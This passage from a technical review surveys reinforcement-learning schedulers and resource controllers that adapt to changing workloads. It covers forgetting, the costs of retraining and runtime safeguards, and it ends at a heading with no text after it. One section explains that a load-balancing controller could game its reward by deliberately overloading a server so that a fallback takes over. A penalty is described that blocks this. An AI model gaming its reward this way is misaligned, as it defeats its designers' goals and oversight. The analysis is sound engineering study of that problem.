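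The method failed on each recording for a different reason. In one, the workload changed gradually, so the old model never suddenly stopped working, and ordinary traffic varied so much that predictions were often wrong anyway. The other had abrupt changes, but they came too close together. The method requires the environment to stay the same for some minimum time after each change, and because it didn't, the method created new models more or less at random.

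### Locally Constrained Policy Optimization

A controller can adapt to a new workload without finding a clear boundary between it and the old one. If the arrival rate climbs from 100 to 200 a second over several hours, no single minute separates the two workloads, but 100 and 200 are plainly different. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) use such differences in a method called Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), which they revised in 2025. LCPO trains one network on recent experience while holding its outputs nearly fixed for past situations that were clearly different from the current one.

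The method separates the context, meaning outside conditions such as arrival rates and job sizes, from the rest of the state. It keeps a buffer of past states and contexts. Before each update, it draws samples from the buffer and keeps those whose context is far from the recent average. Call this set W. It then looks for new network parameters θ that solve

minimize L(θ) on recent experience, subject to D(θ₀, θ) ≤ c, averaged over W.

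Here θ₀ stands for the current parameters. L is the usual policy gradient loss, which falls as the expected return rises, plus a term that encourages exploration. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ between the old and new parameters. The limit c is 0.0001 in the experiments.

Unlike a replay buffer, this buffer is used only to identify situations in which the policy should stay as it is. The controller doesn't learn from the old samples' rewards or repeat their actions, which matters because some of those actions were bad ones taken during exploration. This also allows an on-policy method to use old data.

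To find the update, write the change in parameters as δ = θ − θ₀. For a small change,

L changes by about vᵀδ, and D ≈ ½ δᵀAδ.

The vector v is the slope of the loss. D has no slope term because it is already at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. Its curvature remains, and the matrix A describes it. A standard way to minimize vᵀδ under the constraint is to set the slope of

vᵀδ + λ(½ δᵀAδ − c)

to zero. This gives v + λAδ = 0, so δ = −A⁻¹v/λ. Substituting this into ½ δᵀAδ = c fixes λ, and the update is

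δ = −√(2c / (vᵀA⁻¹v)) × A⁻¹v.

A is large and A⁻¹ is small in directions that would strongly alter old behaviour, so the update takes only small steps in those directions but can take larger ones in directions that affect only the present workload. Inverting A for a whole network would take too long, so the algorithm approximates A⁻¹v by iteration. It then halves the step until it satisfies the constraint and also doesn't change the policy for the present workload too abruptly.

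In the day-and-night example, the constraint would hold the day score near −2. Only w₁ could change much, so training would move it towards 4, the solution that suits both workloads. With c = 0.0001, one update could change the daytime probability of 12% by only about half a percentage point.

That limit applies to the change from the previous policy, not from the policy the controller had at the end of the day, so small changes can add up. In this example, about 60 updates in the same direction, each using the full allowance, would raise the probability from 12% to 50%. The limit also applies to an average over W, so behaviour could drift further for a rare workload than for a common one.

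### The grid with a trap

Hamadanian and colleagues illustrate the method with a game on a 3-by-3 grid. The controller loses one point per step until it reaches the exit. In one mode, the quickest path goes through the centre and scores −3. In the other, the centre contains a trap that deducts 10 points, so the best path is longer and scores −5. The controller observes its position and the current mode.

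Training ran with the trap off for 4,000 rounds, on for 12,000 and then off again. A2C, a standard on-policy method, lost the short path almost as soon as the trap appeared and needed about 2,000 rounds to recover after it disappeared. A version that used a table with 18 rows, one for each combination of nine positions and two modes, forgot nothing. LCPO's preference for the short path weakened somewhat while the trap was on, but LCPO still took that path as soon as the trap was gone.

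### Results on the proxy

The more relevant test used the simulated proxy again, with two additional timeouts and two long workloads built from production records. Each controller ran ten times with different random seeds. The table gives tail latency, presumably in milliseconds, with the reported 95% ranges. The three versions of LCPO differ in how far apart two contexts must be to count as different.

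| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, low threshold | 1,070 ± 10 | 589 ± 43 |
| LCPO, medium threshold | 1,076 ± 16 | 617 ± 62 |
| LCPO, high threshold | 1,048 ± 7 | 586 ± 27 |
| A2C (on-policy) | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| TRPO (on-policy, limits each policy change) | 3,154 ± 464 | 864 ± 105 |
| DDQN (off-policy) | 1,701 ± 47 | 633 ± 7 |
| SAC (off-policy) | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
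| MBCD (change-point detection) | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| MBPO (trains partly on predicted experience) | 2,531 ± 197 | 891 ± 54 |
| Online EWC (protects important weights) | 2,711 ± 232 | 724 ± 22 |
| Best offline oracle | 984 | 509 |

The oracle trained in advance and could replay any part of the workload as often as necessary, so it never had to learn the workloads in sequence. On Workload 1, the best version of LCPO came within 7% of the oracle and had 38% lower latency than the best of the other online methods. LCPO was far more consistent than A2C, whose range on this workload is wide enough to include LCPO's results. This suggests that A2C did well in some runs and very badly in others.

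The second workload gives much weaker support for LCPO. The best LCPO result was 3% below A2C's average, well within the error ranges, and the medium-threshold version did slightly worse than A2C. LCPO's latency on this workload was at least 15% above the oracle's. An operator with similar traffic would have little reason to replace plain A2C.

The choice of threshold had little effect on the results, even though the lowest threshold classified 26.7 times as many samples as "different" as the highest did. This low sensitivity is a practical advantage over change-point detection. In the same paper's tests on simulated physical tasks, the number of policies MBCD created for the same task sometimes ranged from three to seven, depending only on the random seed.

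Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known alternative that also protects old behaviour inside one network. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value that weight i had after earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. LCPO restricts the network's outputs, while EWC restricts individual weights. The online version averages the importance and the old weights over time, so someone has to decide how long the controller should remember. Hamadanian and colleagues found no setting that worked well for every pattern of change. On the proxy, EWC did worse than SAC, the method to which they had added it.

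Nolle and colleagues also had limited success with EWC. Without it, their on-policy controller's success rate on earlier parking tasks had dropped by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training. The best EWC settings reduced that drop to 76 points. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that many reports of success against forgetting come from simple classification tasks, and that the methods tend to do less well in reinforcement learning.

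Across five simulated pendulum and robot tasks with changing wind, LCPO had the best overall score among the online methods. But on one task, a robot arm, both DDQN and EWC beat it under all four wind patterns.

### What LCPO requires

The controller must be able to observe the context. For the proxy, arrival rates and job sizes are easy to record. On a single machine, a scheduler can count the tasks that wake up, but it may not measure how much two programs slow each other down by competing for memory. If this slowdown changed while the recorded context stayed the same, LCPO would treat the new situation as the old one and would not protect the policy it had learned for the old one.

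Like the input-dependent baseline, LCPO assumes that the controller's actions don't affect outside conditions. But many programs wait for one response before sending their next request, so a slow controller receives fewer requests, and the arrival rate partly depends on the controller's performance. LCPO might then mistake the effects of a bad policy for a different workload and preserve the bad behaviour. No experiment has measured how serious this would be.

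The scores also leave out the first 3.5 million decisions of each run, which Hamadanian and colleagues treated as a grace period. At one decision every 500 milliseconds, that is about 20 days, nearly five times the convergence time in their earlier study. LCPO relies on a general exploration bonus that was not developed for changing workloads, and its designers describe efficient exploration as a separate problem. The scores therefore measure how well a controller performs after it has explored, and an operator would still have to accept the delays while it explores.

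The paper also lacks the most useful comparison, which would test LCPO against the 2022 system of separate experts with a detector designed for the proxy. LCPO needs less knowledge of the system and can share what it learns between similar workloads. Experts are easier to inspect, and a new one can't damage the others. Experts seem safer on a machine with two or three well-understood workloads, while LCPO looks more suitable for workloads that change gradually and have no natural categories. The evidence for both comes from simulation.

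### Later attempts

Redovian (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Discrete World Models for Adaptive Load Balancing*, tried to make retraining unnecessary. The controller, also tested in simulation, assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds. It learns a model that predicts how the system will respond, and its recurrent layer carries information from one decision to the next. In principle, it can infer the current workload from recent events and adapt without changing its weights. Its reward improved during training, while A2C's collapsed. Redovian attributes the collapse to catastrophic forgetting.

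The experiment doesn't really test this explanation. Redovian drew new workload settings at random for each of 1,000 training episodes, so no type of workload was absent for long. A single network had done well on the proxy under similarly rapid switching. Unstable training may have caused A2C's collapse instead. The tests were also fairly easy. The stated job sizes, arrival intervals and server speeds imply loads of about 40%, 50% and 83% of capacity, all below the simulator's usual 90%. Redovian acknowledges that the study lacks a trial on a real machine and a comparison without the recurrent layer.

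Two recent systems run on real Linux, and both avoid forgetting by not training while they operate. In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write a sched_ext scheduler with adjustable settings and a small program that selects among three combinations of those settings. One gives every task a long time slice, another lets newly woken tasks move ahead of waiting ones, and the third keeps a separate queue for each processor socket.

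The better scheduling choice depends on the workload. When a database shared its cores with batch computation, long time slices raised its 99th-percentile latency from 18 milliseconds under EEVDF to 4.4 seconds, while letting woken tasks move ahead cut it to 4.3 milliseconds. But on a workload of mostly continuous computation, long time slices nearly doubled throughput, and letting woken tasks move ahead reduced it by 41%.

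Every two seconds, Polymorph measures how many cores are busy and how much processor time tasks use per wake-up. If the cores are at least 99% busy and tasks use at least 400 microseconds per wake-up, it chooses long time slices. If the cores are that busy but tasks use less time per wake-up, it lets woken tasks move ahead. Otherwise it uses separate queues. In a test with six one-minute stages, it changed its setting at most once per stage and always within 2.5 seconds.

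Polymorph improved on EEVDF by an average of 2.75-fold across six workloads, compared with 2.27-fold for the best fixed setting. Two of the workloads were new to it, but all the sched_ext schedulers performed about equally well on those. As Sysman and colleagues acknowledge, those two results show only that Polymorph did no harm. A workload that needed something other than these three combinations would get a poor one every time it returned.

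In *Beyond the Monolithic Scheduler*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe LAPS, a later version of their Adaptive Scheduling Agent that recalls whole schedulers instead of settings. Linux has to check and compile a new sched_ext scheduler before activating it, which briefly uses a lot of processor time. The classifier could misidentify this as a new, calculation-heavy workload, and the agent would then switch again and create another false signal. The researchers had to deal with this problem, which doesn't arise when a simulator swaps one network for another.

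To prevent this, Wang and colleagues loaded schedulers during training without activating them. The machine did all the work of switching schedulers, but its scheduling stayed the same, so the classifier learned to ignore the disturbance from switching. In their tests, LAPS scored 8.91% higher than EEVDF on average and reached 98.7% of the best score possible with the schedulers on its list.

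## What retraining costs, and when it pays

LAPS and Polymorph never train while they run, which works as long as one of their stored options suits the workload. When none does, an operator can keep using a poor option, go back to a heuristic or train a new policy. Training is worthwhile only if the workload then lasts long enough for the improvement to outweigh the time and computing resources spent on training.

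### What one retraining costs

The most detailed figures come from cloud autoscaling, which is slower than processor scheduling. An autoscaler decides how much processor time and memory each application gets and how many copies of it run. Qiu (2024), in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, studied FIRM, an autoscaler trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward combines how fully applications use their resources with how well they meet a performance target, such as answering 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. Qiu trained FIRM until it converged, changed the workload, and measured how far the reward fell and how long FIRM took to converge again.

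| Change | Fall in reward | Episodes to converge again |
|---|---|---|
| A different application | 45.6% | About 230 |
| Low daily load to high | 21.8% | About 107 |
| High daily load to low | 19.9% | About 98 |
| Larger files | 12.8% | About 70 |

The fall in reward roughly measures the loss from leaving a stale policy in place. Each episode lasted 100 decisions, so 230 episodes would take 6.4 hours at one decision a second, the rate in FIRM's original experiments.

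Exploration can do even more harm. For about 400 episodes, agents that started from scratch did worse than the hand-written autoscalers in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on clusters. The agents missed performance targets 56 times as often in the first 100 episodes and still 10 times as often in the last 100. Qiu puts the hand-written autoscalers at five misses per 100 episodes, so the agents missed about 500 targets over the whole learning period, when the autoscalers would have missed about 20. The agents also left more processor capacity unused.

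Training can take little computing power. FIRM's training used about a fifth of one core, although Zhao and colleagues' scheduler needed a whole server for 5 to 7 hours per policy. Collecting data before learning starts can also be quick, taking 100 seconds for a system called RAPID.

None of these studies gives a figure for validation. The nearest figure for release comes from Meta, where engineers shipped updates to a hand-written sched_ext policy in days. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of machine learning on streaming data, notes that after someone triggers retraining, the old model stays in service until the new one is live. Slow validation and release therefore take up staff time and also keep the system on a stale or fallback policy for longer.

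### A break-even rule

Suppose a trained policy gains g per hour over whatever would run otherwise, and exploration loses d per hour against the same alternative. Training takes T hours, the workload lasts D hours in total, and K covers fixed costs such as computing, validation and release. Retraining pays if

g(D − T) > dT + K.

With the invented figures g = 10, d = 30, T = 6, D = 24 and K = 50, retraining gains 10 × 18 = 180 and loses 30 × 6 + 50 = 230, for a net loss of 50. It would break even if the workload lasted 29 hours or if training took 4.75 hours. Each hour cut from training improves the net result by g + d = 40, because it replaces an hour of exploration with an hour of use.

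Now let the same workload return once, for another 24 hours.

| Illustrative case | Gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workload never returns | 180 | 230 | No |
| It returns, and the controller remembers the policy | 180 + 240 = 420 | 230 | Yes |
| It returns, and the controller has forgotten the policy | 180 + 180 = 360 | 230 + 230 = 460 | No |

Retraining yields a net gain after the workload returns once, provided the controller remembers what it learned. If it forgets, each return adds another loss of 50, so retraining never yields a net gain. Preventing forgetting is worth 290 in this example, the difference between a gain of 190 and a loss of 100.

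The result depends heavily on what retraining is compared with, which should be the better of the stale policy and the available heuristic. Against a good heuristic, g can be zero or negative, and then no workload lasts long enough to make retraining worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues' latency policy had higher latency than CFS and also cost more, so retraining the same design for each new workload would be hard to justify.

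Training on a spare machine removes d, though K then has to include that machine's time. The live system meanwhile keeps its old policy. If validation and release take V hours, the rule becomes

g(D − T − V) > K.

With V = 4, the gain in the one-day example is 140, and retraining pays as long as the fixed costs stay below that.

### Reusing what other applications taught

Since training time affects both sides of the rule, most research on the problem aims to make training shorter. FIRM uses transfer learning, which starts a new controller from the weights of an old one. Qiu trained a general agent on all the services in a train-booking application, and it converged in about 15,000 iterations. A single-service agent that started from a general agent's weights converged in about 2,000. The general agent earned only 6% less reward than one trained for a single service from the start, so an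 operator could reasonably skip the specialized version.

The running times are less clear. Qiu equates 1,000 iterations with about 30 minutes, so the transferred agent would take one hour and the general one 7.5 hours. But the dissertation also gives a time step of one second and 300 steps per iteration, which would make 1,000 full iterations take 83 hours. The ratio between the two agents' times is therefore more reliable than either time.

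FIRM also speeds up training by deliberately overloading processors, memory and networks, so that the agent encounters rare problems early. This is sensible on a test cluster, but on a live one it would add to d.

Qiu's later system, AWARE, uses meta-learning, which trains a model across many applications so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. One network condenses 20 high-scoring episodes from the current application into 64 numbers, called an embedding, that capture how the application responds to extra resources and how its load varies. A second network uses the embedding and the usual state to choose the action. Because the second network's inputs already describe the application, its weights need less adjustment for a new one.

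To test this, Qiu generated 1,000 synthetic applications from 16 kinds of production work, trained AWARE on 800 and tested it on the rest. AWARE adapted 5.5 times as fast as transfer learning, and 4.6 times as fast as a version of transfer learning whose state included a load forecast and a table of past performance, so extra information alone doesn't explain the gain. However, all 1,000 applications combined the same 16 kinds of work. Qiu acknowledges that an application outside the range of the training set would still need ordinary training.

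In the illustrative one-day example, a 5.5-fold speed-up would cut T to 1.1 hours. The gain would be 229 and the cost 83, so retraining would be well worthwhile if pre-training were left out of the calculation. Training AWARE's embedding network took about 312 hours on a server processor.

In FLASH, which extends the method to other controllers, pre-training on 200 applications took 6,900 episodes, or 5.2 hours on a graphics processor, and each new application then needed about 42 more. Shared among 60 applications, the pre-training adds 115 episodes to each, for a total of 157. Shared among 800, it adds about nine. Qiu found that meta-learning required less training than transfer learning only beyond about 60 applications. A cloud provider could easily run enough applications to justify the pre-training, but the owner of one server with three workloads never would.

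Qiu also tried FLASH on the agent from *SOL* that adjusts a server's clock speed, a task closer to an operating system's work. Before any retraining, a change of application or processor cut the agent's reward by 39% without FLASH and by 7.1% with it. Retraining with FLASH was then 9.2 times as fast as with transfer learning.

### Learning within minutes on one server

In *RAPID*, Penney, Li and colleagues designed a controller that can start with no knowledge of a workload. It divides one server between an important service and background work by adjusting memory bandwidth and clock speed. They report that cloud workloads typically run for less than one to two hours, while earlier reinforcement learning controllers took hours to train. If training took longer than the workload ran, such a controller would never finish learning.

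Noise in the latency measurements causes much of the delay. In one study's tests, the 99th-percentile latency measured over one second could differ from its long-term average by more than 100%. A controller therefore has to average over several seconds before it can tell whether an action helped.

RAPID learns to predict latency instead of waiting to measure it. It first tries about 20 settings for five seconds each, recording latency and nine hardware counters, such as the number of cache misses. It then uses these samples to fit a small model that estimates long-term latency from the counters. After this phase, which takes about 100 seconds, the controller can calculate a reward every 0.2 seconds instead of every five, which gives it 25 times as much experience per minute.

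RAPID also never explores more than one step beyond the setting it currently rates best, because giving background work even one step more resources can sometimes raise latency by orders of magnitude.

In the example Penney and colleagues plot, the policy settled in about 50 seconds. Sampling and learning together would then take 150 seconds, leaving about 96% of a one-hour workload for using the policy. They compared RAPID with a similar controller that learned from measured latency every five seconds. Across four services with changing demand, background work ran 21% faster under RAPID. Latency exceeded its target by an average of 0.03% under RAPID, compared with 0.74% under the other controller.

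These results are impressive, but RAPID has an easier task than a processor scheduler. It chooses among 36 combinations of two settings, whereas Core_Net picks one of 50 cores for every task. RAPID's reward is also only as accurate as its latency predictions. If the workload shifts so that the counters no longer indicate latency reliably, the controller could quickly learn to choose the wrong settings. RAPID continually compares recent predictions with real measurements to correct for bias, which reduced the prediction error by about 10% on average.

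### Extending a model instead of replacing it

*Enhancing Cluster Scheduling in HPC* (Sliwko and Mizera-Pietraszko, 2025) reduces the work of updating a model by keeping most of the old one. The model is a classifier and uses no reinforcement learning. It estimates how many machines in a cluster could run a task, given the task's stated requirements. New requirements kept appearing over a month of Google's records, and each one needed a new input to the network.

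The new input's weights start at zero, so at first the network behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts the new weights at full speed and the old input weights at a tenth of that speed. An update took 1 to 6 minutes on a laptop, compared with 8 to 33 minutes for full retraining. Over four sets of records, the extended models needed 459 passes through the training data instead of 2,016, and they were more accurate on three of the four.

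If an extended model misses its accuracy targets after 100 passes, the system discards it and starts a new one, and it stops after ten failed attempts. A learned scheduler would benefit from a similar limit, since failed retraining could otherwise use up resources indefinitely. The timings probably don't carry over, because the right answer for each task follows from the records and this classifier never had to explore.

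### Learning from the heuristic's logs

A controller can avoid the worst of its early exploration by learning from the heuristic already in use. In AWARE, the Kubernetes rules manage a new application while the learned policy trains on a log of their decisions. The policy later takes over and continues learning from its own decisions. This cut missed performance targets during training by a factor of 16.9 compared with learning live from the start.

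Logs contain only the actions that the heuristic chose, and a network's estimates for other actions can be badly wrong. AWARE therefore keeps its offline policy close to the logged actions. This is safer, but it limits how far the policy can improve on the heuristic before it starts exploring. Learning from logs this way suits off-policy methods, while an on-policy method would need something like a simulator built from the logs.

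AWARE's test for the handover also looks weak. The published algorithm gives control to the learned policy once the average of recent rewards reaches a threshold. Qiu set this at 130, about the reward the Kubernetes rules produce. But those rules are still making the decisions at this stage, so the recent rewards appear to measure their performance and not the policy's. Qiu observed that the handover never happened with a higher threshold, which fits this reading. An operator who copies the design should test the learned policy separately before giving it control.

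### When to start retraining

Production systems commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, according to *When to Retrain*, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated trigger works better. A fixed schedule makes costs predictable, and an operator can plan retraining for just after a known change, such as an operating-system upgrade. But weekly retraining can leave a stale policy in place for almost a week after a jump in load, and it costs just as much when nothing has changed.

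The second kind of trigger compares current arrival rates, task lengths or other inputs with those in the training data. It can react before performance suffers, but it can also react to harmless changes. Polymorph's two unfamiliar workloads could have set off such a trigger for no benefit, since all the sched_ext schedulers performed about equally well on them.

AWARE monitors performance directly and starts retraining when the average of recent rewards falls too low or their spread grows too wide. It stops when both recover. Qiu set the trigger at a fall of about 2.6%, and AWARE then missed performance targets about a third as often as a controller that never retrained. A tighter setting kept it retraining constantly, with no time left to use the policy, while looser settings brought it closer to never retraining.

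A fixed performance threshold would be a particularly poor trigger for retraining a scheduler near full load, where a modest rise in arrivals can quadruple response times under any policy. Retraining can't add capacity to the machine. The performance gap between the controller and its fallback under similar load would be a better trigger, although measuring it means occasionally running the fallback.

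The break-even rule depends on future gains, which none of these triggers estimates. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proposes forecasting performance and weighing it against the cost of retraining. For resource controllers, Qiu found that the similarity between two applications' embeddings indicates both how far the reward will drop and how many episodes retraining will need. An operator could use this to roughly estimate g and T before retraining, but would still have to guess how long the workload will last. Qiu warns that if applications change often enough, retraining can cost more than it gains.

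### False alarms and deliberate ones

Any automatic trigger will sometimes fire when nothing important has changed. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule for such uncertainty. Retrain if

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of failing to retrain after a real shift.

In the illustrative case where the workload returns and the controller retains what it learned, retraining loses 230 whether or not the shift is real, and gains 420 if it is. Retraining therefore makes sense only if the probability of a real shift exceeds 230/420, or about 55%. If the workload never returns, the gain is only 180, so retraining would not be justified even if the shift were certain.

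Frequent checks can make even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose a detector checks once an hour and wrongly reports a shift 1% of the time. It will raise about 1.7 false alarms a week, costing about 390 in total. If one real shift also occurs each week and responding to it brings a net gain of 190, the detector loses money even if it catches every real shift. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* suggests requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods than around events that often bring change, such as a product launch.

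A program could also trigger alarms on purpose. On a shared server, one customer's program could alternate between thousands of tiny tasks and a few long ones until the scheduler began to retrain. The exploration would then worsen performance for everyone on the machine. The risk is greater if retraining starts automatically, as it could with the guardrails that Saxena and colleagues propose. The program might also behave during training in ways that teach the new policy to favour it.

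No one seems to have published a test of such an attack on a processor scheduler. The closest evidence comes from web firewalls that learn which requests to allow. *WAPP* (2026) assumes that an attacker can target the live traffic used for training, and filters out untrusted observations before training. A scheduler could similarly cap each customer's share of the training data and require a shift to appear in several customers' work before it retrains. A daily limit on retraining would also reduce the damage, although an attacker could then use up the limit and leave the scheduler unable to retrain after a real shift.

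## Limiting harm while the controller runs

A bad policy may run a machine for some time before anyone can retrain or replace it. The usual protection has three parts: a monitor that checks the system for signs of trouble, a fallback policy (a trusted heuristic) that takes over from the learned controller if the monitor finds any, and a return rule that determines when the learned controller resumes control.

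Engineers used this design long before anyone applied it to learned schedulers. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for physical control systems such as aircraft. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Engineers work out in advance the states from which the simple controller can still restore safety, and the system switches to that controller before leaving those states.

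The switch has to come early because a fallback needs time to work. Suppose a service can tolerate 100 queued requests, and a bad policy adds 60 a second to the queue. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the queue gains 30 requests in that time, so the alarm has to go off at 70 or earlier:

alarm threshold ≤ tolerable queue − growth rate × reaction time

Designers of computer systems mostly choose such limits by experiment, because they rarely have a model as good as the physics of flight that aircraft designers use to calculate theirs.

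### A load balancer with training wheels

In 2019, Mao and colleagues applied the same three parts to reinforcement learning, without citing Simplex, and called them "training wheels". They tested it on the simulated load balancer whose workload they abruptly changed three times. For each request, the controller picks one of ten servers and one of seven timeouts, after which it may send a duplicate to another server.

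The system counts as safe while every queue is shorter than 100 requests. When a queue reaches that length, the fallback sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until all the queues are empty. Safety depends on work arriving more slowly than the servers can complete it. The load balancer can't measure this directly, so it uses queue length instead.

This arrangement gives the controller a way to cheat. Early in training its choices are nearly random, and the fallback does better. The controller could therefore earn a higher reward by overloading a server as fast as possible and letting the fallback take over. To prevent this, Mao and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

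cost = Σ Δt × M + β × Σ Δt × F

Here Δt is the time since the previous action, M is the number of unfinished requests, and F is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. With β set to 500, running the fallback adds the same penalty as 500 more unfinished requests.

Suppose an average of 400 requests are unfinished under a clumsy policy, 150 under the fallback and 100 under a good policy. If training only minimizes this number, the clumsy policy does better by triggering the fallback. The penalty adds 500 per unit of time in the fallback, which raises the fallback's total to 650, so even the clumsy policy does better by avoiding it, and the good policy is still the best of the three.

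Mao and colleagues also prove that if the best policy never enters an unsafe state, forbidding those states doesn't change which policy is best. The proof assumes an infinite penalty and a best policy with no chance of reaching a queue of 100, but with random arrivals every policy has some tiny chance of reaching one. The result gives some reason to think that the penalty steers learning toward the right policy, but it doesn't show that a penalty of 500 is large enough.

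The fallback also serves as a sign that the workload has changed. If the controller violates the safety condition after 500,000 decisions without needing the fallback, training puts more weight on exploration. Each violation adds 1 to this weight, to a maximum of 10, and each decision then removes 0.0001, so the extra exploration fades over at most 100,000 decisions. Mao and colleagues doubt that this rule would suit other systems, because exploration can itself cause violations.

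Without the training wheels, response times grew without limit during the first 1% of the experiment. With them, the longest queue stayed below 300 even after the workload changes, and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. After adapting, the controller beat the best fixed heuristic by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third.

The claim that the controller "never performs worse than the safe fallback policy" is too strong. The fallback takes over only after the controller has built up a long queue that might never have formed under the fallback alone. The controller also learns nothing while the fallback runs, because its on-policy training has to discard that experience. Most of that experience comes just after a workload change, when new experience is most useful.

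### Why the return rule needs its own threshold

Hamadanian and colleagues used a similar safeguard for their simulated request proxy. When any queue exceeds 50 requests, the safeguard takes over and turns duplication off. It gives control back only when every queue is below 3. The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching back and forth, as it does in a thermostat.

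The earlier example of a server that can complete 100 requests a second and receives 80 shows why the gap is necessary. With 50 requests queued, a new one waits half a second, which is long enough for the proxy to duplicate every request. The server then receives 160 requests a second, and the queue grows by 60 a second.

With a single threshold of 50, the fallback would take over at 51 and stop the duplicates. The queue would then shrink by 20 requests a second, reaching 50 again after 50 milliseconds. The learned controller would take over again, resume duplicating and push the queue to 51 within another 17 milliseconds. Control would switch between them about 30 times a second, and every request would keep waiting half a second. A slower monitor would switch less often but let the queue length vary more.

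With a return threshold of 3, the fallback keeps control for about 2.5 seconds while the queue falls from 51 to 2. A new request then waits about 20 milliseconds. If the controller uses the longest timeout, 300 milliseconds, few requests time out, so the proxy sends few duplicates and the queue stays short. If the controller picks a very short timeout, it may overload the servers again, but it at least collects data on short queues.

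A low return threshold can keep the learned controller out of action near full load. At 95 requests a second, the same queue would take almost 10 seconds to drain. At 100 or more it wouldn't drain at all, so the controller couldn't return or adapt until the load fell.

### Separating learning from acting

Queue lengths show a problem only after it has begun. SOL, Wang and colleagues' framework for learning agents on cloud nodes, adds earlier checks. It splits each agent into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, trains the model and makes predictions that each have an expiry time. The actuator loop changes the machine's settings. If no fresh prediction arrives in time, the actuator takes a safe default action, so a slow or crashed model can't block it. Delays are common because agents run at lower priority than customers' work.

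SOL requires developers to write several checks for every agent. One rejects implausible readings before the model can learn from them. Another regularly assesses the model's accuracy. While the model fails this check, SOL withholds its predictions from the actuator but lets it keep training so it can recover. A third check measures the agent's effect on the machine or its customers, whatever the state of the model. Operators can also use a clean-up function to stop an agent and restore the machine without knowing how the agent works.

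The three agents need different versions of these checks:

- The clock-speed agent uses reinforcement learning and tries a random speed 10% of the time. If raising the speed has recently earned too little compared with the expected reward at normal speed, it goes back to normal speed apart from its random trials.
- The idle-core agent predicts how many cores customers will need in the next 25 milliseconds. It discards readings from periods when customers use all their cores, because those readings don't show how many more they wanted. It returns every borrowed core if customers' work waits too long for a processor.
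- The memory agent scans a random 10% of memory regions at the highest rate and stops trusting its model if the model's own scanning schedule misses more than 25% of accesses. If more than 20% of accesses go to the slower memory where it puts little-used data, it moves the 100 busiest regions back.

Wang and colleagues then broke the agents on purpose.

| Fault | Agent | Without the relevant safeguard | With it |
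|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings out of range | Clock speed | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Model always picks the top speed for disk-bound work | Clock speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Model stalls for 30 seconds as work ends | Clock speed | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Misleading readings at full use | Idle cores | Up to 40% higher 99th-percentile latency | Well under 10% |
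| Model stalls for 1 second as demand rises | Idle cores | Up to 30% higher 99th-percentile latency | As little as a third of that increase |
| Memory use that is hard to learn | Memory | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

These are large improvements for little extra code. The idle-core agent grew from 1,900 lines to 1,990. But the tests ran on one server, and most of the faults closely matched a check the researchers had just written, while a real failure may not match any of the checks.

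The memory test is more convincing because the difficulty came from the workload, which repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80. With only the check on the agent's effects, the agent took several minutes to recover from a run of poor predictions. The accuracy check avoided this problem by blocking those predictions. Wang and colleagues describe the check on effects as a "lagging indicator" and a last line of defence.

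### Guardrails inside the kernel

Saxena and colleagues object that each set of SOL checks belongs to one agent, which makes it hard to enforce a goal that depends on several controllers, such as fairness between programs. They propose guardrails that kernel developers would write separately from any model. Each guardrail would specify a property, from one of six kinds they list, along with when to check it and what to do if it doesn't hold. Software would turn this description into a monitor that runs in the kernel.

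| Property | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | A new set of programs produces unfamiliar inputs |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Measurement noise changes the decision |
| Decisions are legal | The model allocates more memory than is available |
| Decisions are good enough | A caching model does worse than random choice |
| The model's overhead is smaller than its benefit | Running the model takes longer than it saves |
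| The system stays fair and keeps every task moving | A ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

A guardrail can respond to a violation in four ways: report it for later study, replace the learned policy with a fallback, request retraining, or lower the priority of some tasks or even kill them. Saxena and colleagues would kill tasks only when no fallback is feasible. Retraining happens offline, so the immediate problem continues unless a fallback runs in the meantime.

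One demonstration of a guardrail uses LinnOS, a learned controller for flash storage. LinnOS predicts whether a drive will answer a request quickly. If it predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. A false submission occurs when the model wrongly predicts a fast answer and the request goes to a slow drive. The guardrail checks the rate of false submissions once a second and disables the model if the rate exceeds 5%. After the guardrail disabled the model, average latency was lower than in LinnOS without the guardrail.

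The published rule has no condition for turning the model back on. Adding a second threshold wouldn't be enough, because a disabled model makes no predictions and so gives the guardrail no new false submissions to count. SOL avoids this problem by continuing to run a distrusted model without acting on its predictions. A scheduler's guardrail could do the same, but the machine would use processor time on predictions that have no effect.

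The proposal is a workshop paper, and its only demonstration covers storage, not processor scheduling. The paper doesn't measure how much the checks slow the kernel or how often they raise false alarms. The LDOS team's article for SIGOPS still cites it as the team's work on run-time monitors, and no fuller implementation seems to have appeared.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

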